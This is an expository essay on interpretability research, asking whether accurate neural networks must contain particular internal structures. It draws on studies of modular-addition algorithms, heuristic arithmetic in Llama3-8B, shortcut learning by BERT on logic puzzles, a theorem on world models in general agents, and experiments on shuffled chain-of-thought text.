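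In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about the maps researchers use to match a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any algorithm can be matched to any network. They perfectly matched an algorithm for the two-name task to language models with random parameters, which can't do the task. This is possible because a sufficiently complicated map can do the computing itself, much as a powerful probe can.

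One reply is to allow only simple maps, and most researchers already use linear ones. This blocks the proof, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption that models store the relevant variables linearly. Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, accepting several explanations as long as each predicts the model's behaviour and helps to control it. Those who want a single explanation would need stricter criteria. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* takes the cautious position that an effect on behaviour is necessary for a real mechanism but does not prove that one is there.

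The objection weakens claims about reasoning more than claims about components. If removing certain activations makes 75 of 95 correct answers wrong, that result holds whichever algorithm describes the activations. But it doesn't show that the model needs a reasoning tree if a description without a tree fits the results equally well.

An experiment can distinguish between two such descriptions only if they predict different results. Suppose a prompt says that Anne is kind, that kind people are green and that rude people are blue. An experimenter then replaces the model's internal value for "kind" with the one for "rude". If the model combines the fact about Anne with the matching rule, it should now answer that she is blue. If it recognises the question and recalls a stored answer, it should still answer green.

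## Whether accuracy can be reached without the structure

At least two methods can find the second smallest of the numbers 7, 3, 9 and 5. One selects the two smallest, 3 and 5, and takes the larger. Another counts how many of the numbers are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0, 3 and 1, and picks the number with a count of 1. Both return 5, and both are right on every list of distinct numbers. Only the first follows the tree that Hou and colleagues looked for, because the second never puts the two smallest numbers into a set.

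A removal test applies to only one trained model. The counting method is already a counterexample to the broadest claim, that any system that does the task needs the tree. Models trained in the usual way might still depend on it. In GPT-2, for example, no position can attend to later ones, so the model can't compare the 7 with the rest of the list at the position of the 7. Constraints like this may lead training to favour one method over another, and only studies of trained models can show which methods training produces.

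### Two algorithms for modular addition

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 59. People do the same with 12 when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. In many of the trained networks, the internal representations of the 59 numbers lie on a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

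Some networks then add the two angles, which the researchers call the Clock algorithm. Others use the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point midway between the two numbers and checks which slice of the circle it falls in. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies towards 3, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies towards 9, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, since 18 wraps round to 6, so the line through the midpoint and the centre identifies the sum.

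If *a* and *b* are the inputs, *c* is a possible answer and *w* is the angle between successive numbers, the two algorithms score *c* as follows:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores are highest when *c* is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

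The researchers compared two networks, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention weights. Both were 100 per cent accurate. The network with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. Someone who had considered only the Clock algorithm might have accepted 75 per cent as a decent fit.

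When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, the networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other. Many used neither algorithm. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers had circular representations, so even the circle is not necessary for accuracy on this task.

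The Pizza network also contained three extra circles that it hardly used. It was 99.7 per cent accurate with only its three main circles and 16.7 per cent accurate with only the extra ones. Elsewhere the paper gives 91.4 per cent for a version that keeps three circles. The researchers suspect that the extra circles helped early in training, then lost most of their influence but remained visible.

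Later work casts doubt on whether the two algorithms are different. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and together the groups single out one answer.

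Whether a structure is necessary therefore depends on how abstractly we describe it. Adding angles isn't necessary, but combining several partial clues might be what all these networks have in common. Selecting and counting are different ways to find the second smallest number, but both compare sizes. Even if one description fit every trained network, that would not show that the task requires the structure it describes, because a table of all 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums would also give the right answers.

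### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that four language models, including Llama3-8B, do arithmetic quite differently from children, who learn to subtract column by column, borrowing where necessary. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough for the model to represent each as a single token.

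The researchers first used activation patching to find the components that affect the answer. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with average values, the correct answer's score stayed at 96 per cent of its normal level, on a scale where replacing everything gives 0.

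Within those MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation. Most respond to a simple pattern. For example, one becomes active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers between 130 and 160, and a third raises the scores of numbers that end in 8. Then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise, and the model can output it without borrowing or working through the columns. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics. They found that 91 per cent of the important neurons fit at least one of the patterns they defined.

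The model needs its collection of rules to be accurate, though it rarely needs a particular one. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered average accuracy on the problems it applies to from 95 to 66 per cent. But when Nikankin and colleagues removed 25 neurons per layer, belonging to several of the rules that apply to a problem, accuracy fell almost to zero at every stage of training they tested in Pythia-6.9B. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

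Llama3-8B gets some of these problems wrong with this method. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to the ones it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support. The study doesn't show whether accuracy holds for longer numbers, which take up several tokens. The researchers also caution that they defined the patterns themselves, and that models that split numbers into single digits might learn another method.

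### High accuracy on logic puzzles without the general rule

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied logic puzzles much like those in ProofWriter. Each puzzle lists facts about Alice and rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and the task is to decide whether a further statement follows. The longest proofs take six steps.

The researchers first showed that BERT is large enough to solve these puzzles by reasoning. They set its parameters by hand so that each layer after the first applied the rules once to everything proved so far. This version was 100 per cent accurate on puzzles of up to ten steps.

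They then trained ordinary copies of BERT on puzzles generated in two ways. In "rules first", they drew facts and rules at random and worked out what follows. In "answers first", they chose which statements are true and then drew facts and rules that agree with those choices. Either method can produce every puzzle of this kind, but some are more likely under one than the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent by number of proof steps.

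| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A model that had learned the rules of logic would do equally well on both kinds of puzzle. Training on a mixture of the two didn't solve the problem. The model correctly answered 95.6 per cent of six-step puzzles from the mixture, but 55.2 per cent of those from a slightly altered version of the answers-first puzzles, which had more alternative proofs.

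The models had partly learned to use statistical cues. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 93 per cent of puzzles with 80 rules. When Zhang and colleagues largely removed this cue from the training data, accuracy on six-step answers-first puzzles rose from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent. Removing every such cue is impractical, because they would have had to generate at least 55 times as many puzzles to balance a single combination of three cues.

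The one-step result for the model trained on answers-first puzzles bears most directly on Hou and colleagues' study, whose ProofWriter questions needed at most one step. This model solved every one-step puzzle in the usual test but only two thirds of those generated by the other method. Finetuned LLaMA's perfect accuracy on ProofWriter, despite low values of S_P1, could therefore in principle come from a procedure that doesn't follow the tree. But LLaMA is a much larger model than BERT, and BERT's failures don't show which procedure LLaMA uses.

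Newer models are far more capable, but researchers still find them using shortcuts. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, in which models trained to write out their reasoning did well on visual puzzles by exploiting surface features. The researchers interviewed for the article agreed that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

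### Is the structure necessary for generalisation?

Someone who thinks the structure is necessary could reply that shortcuts work only on familiar kinds of questions. On this view, a model may do well on an ordinary test without the reasoning tree, but it needs the tree to stay accurate on unfamiliar kinds.

BERT's results support part of this. The cues that gave it high accuracy on one set of puzzles failed on another, and weakening one of these cues improved generalisation. Generalisation can also rule out simple memorisation. Hou and colleagues trained each copy of GPT-2 on fewer than a million of the roughly 10³¹ possible lists of 16 different numbers from 1 to 100, so a copy that gets new lists right can't have stored all the answers.

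Even without shortcuts or memorisation, a model could use a method other than the tree. To generalise fully, it needs a method that is correct on all the questions, and a task can have several such methods. The counting method works on every list, and the Clock and Pizza networks were both perfectly accurate on their validation data.

Logic puzzles can also be solved by more than one method. In the earlier puzzle, Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. One program starts from the fact that Erin is cold and works forward to the conclusion that she is white. Another starts from the question of whether she is white and works backward through the rules, checking whether she is rough and then whether she is cold. Both programs solve every puzzle of this kind, but they go through the statements in opposite orders. A probe could probably recover each statement's place in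 the tree from either program, so a high probing score would not show which of them a model resembles.

A weaker claim holds for every system. If a puzzle has only one proof, deleting any statement in that proof changes the correct answer from "true" to "false". If a model is right on the original puzzle and all these altered versions, its answers must depend on every statement in the proof. It therefore needs information about the useful statements, which S_P1 is meant to measure. But the model may store this information where a probe can't find it, and the argument doesn't show the order in which the model uses the statements.

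The model trained on rules-first puzzles did generalise to some extent. It got 99.3 per cent of two-step puzzles from the other method right, and failed only on longer proofs. It may have learned to apply rules a few times and relied on cues after that. Zhang and colleagues judged the models by their answers and did not look for a tree in their activations, so the results don't show whether the model that generalised better had more of the structure.

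A direct test of the reply would require many models that are equally accurate on familiar questions. A researcher could measure how clearly the tree appears in each model and check whether those with a clearer tree do better on questions from a new distribution. Ablating the tree in the models that generalise would then show whether their accuracy on the new questions depends on it.

### World models in general agents

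The strongest argument that every capable system needs some structure is a mathematical proof. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that no agent, whatever its architecture or training, can pursue a wide range of goals without having learned how its environment works.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent always sees which state it is in. It also assumes that at least two actions are available and that the probability that an action leads from one state to another stays the same over time. In the proof, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

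The agent must also be competent at goals with several parts. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the largest number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in sequence. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so an agent with δ = 0 is optimal.

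Anyone who knows which action such an agent takes for each goal in each situation can then work out the environment's probabilities. If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose *P* is 0.5 and the agent can handle goals with 201 sub-goals. The estimate is off by at most 0.05 if the agent is perfect, and by at most about 0.07 if it succeeds only half as often as a perfect agent.

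In the proof, we extract this information by giving the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be achieved. For example, pulling a lever might sometimes turn on a red light. We ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times and make the light turn on either at most 20 times or more than 20 times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. If we raise the threshold and the agent switches at around 30, the lever must turn on the light about 30 per cent of the time.

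The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve with its next action even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The result otherwise seems fairly robust. In a simulated environment with 20 states, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state, and shows that competence at a narrower set of goals is enough.

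The theorem uses only the agent's choices, not its activations, so it doesn't show that an accurate language model must contain a reasoning tree. The selecting and counting programs give the same answer for every list, so no procedure that relies only on their answers can show that only one of them forms a set of the smallest numbers.

Richens and colleagues make a similar point in their discussion of limitations. They prove that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or in any other particular way. An agent that looked up every action in an enormous table would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore establishes that certain information must be present, but not that a model computes with it in a given order.

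The theorem also concerns a different structure, the probabilities of moving between states of an environment, whereas a reasoning tree describes how statements combine into an answer. The theorem requires competence at many goals, while each copy of GPT-2 in Hou and colleagues' study had only one task. A comparable theorem for logic puzzles might show that a model able to answer every question about a set of facts and rules must encode all their consequences. But the model's answers would still not show the steps it took to reach them.

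### Order and content in written reasoning

A similar question arises about written reasoning. Models are often more accurate when they write out their reasoning before answering, but the text may not need to be a correct argument in the right order. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots could replace readable reasoning, and a 2025 study in which 30 to 60 per cent of the written steps had little causal effect on the answer.

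In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) tested which features of written reasoning matter for accuracy. One model wrote out its reasoning on a question, and then another model, or sometimes the same one, was given that text, intact or shuffled, and had to answer. To preserve short stretches of the text, the researchers cut it into blocks of a few words and shuffled the blocks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one pair of models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and hard mathematics problems (MATH-Hard).

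| Reasoning supplied | Multiple choice | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| Intact | 84.2 | 72.3 |

The shuffled three-word blocks gave 83 per cent of the intact text's improvement on the multiple-choice questions and 75 per cent on the mathematics problems. With some other pairs of models, the blocks had to be longer to have a comparable effect. Shuffling whole sentences made almost no difference on either set, so the answering model's accuracy hardly depended on the order of the steps. Wang and Wei also found that deleting explicit statements of the answer had little effect, and that encyclopedia passages on the same topic gave almost no improvement.

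These findings are about reading a finished argument. The shuffled text still contains the intermediate results, and a reader can use them out of order even though the model that wrote them may have needed to produce them in order.

In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the content of the steps matters. They took 1,671 mathematics problems with solutions written by OpenAI's o3 model and built a graph for each, linking the expressions in the question to the answer through the expressions in the solution. When they gave the solutions to 15 other models and blocked attention to the intermediate expressions in the graph, all 15 became less certain of the answer.

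On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, blocking these expressions changed the first token of the answer in 70.9 per cent of cases on average. Blocking everything in the solution except these expressions changed it in only 10.3 per cent. On two sets of harder problems, most models showed no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of blocking, perhaps because more of the argument there is in the surrounding words.

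Saha and colleagues measured changes in the answer rather than accuracy, so the 70.9 per cent is not a probability of necessity. The blocked expressions can also include a final line that states the answer, as in "x = 28 + 21 − 44 = 5", so part of the effect may come from the model no longer being able to copy the answer from that line.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can depend on the intermediate results without depending on their order. Wang and Wei changed the order of the text but kept its words, while Saha and colleagues hid the expressions. Shuffling the steps in the KisMATH solutions, after deleting any that state the answer, would test both kinds of dependence on the same problems.
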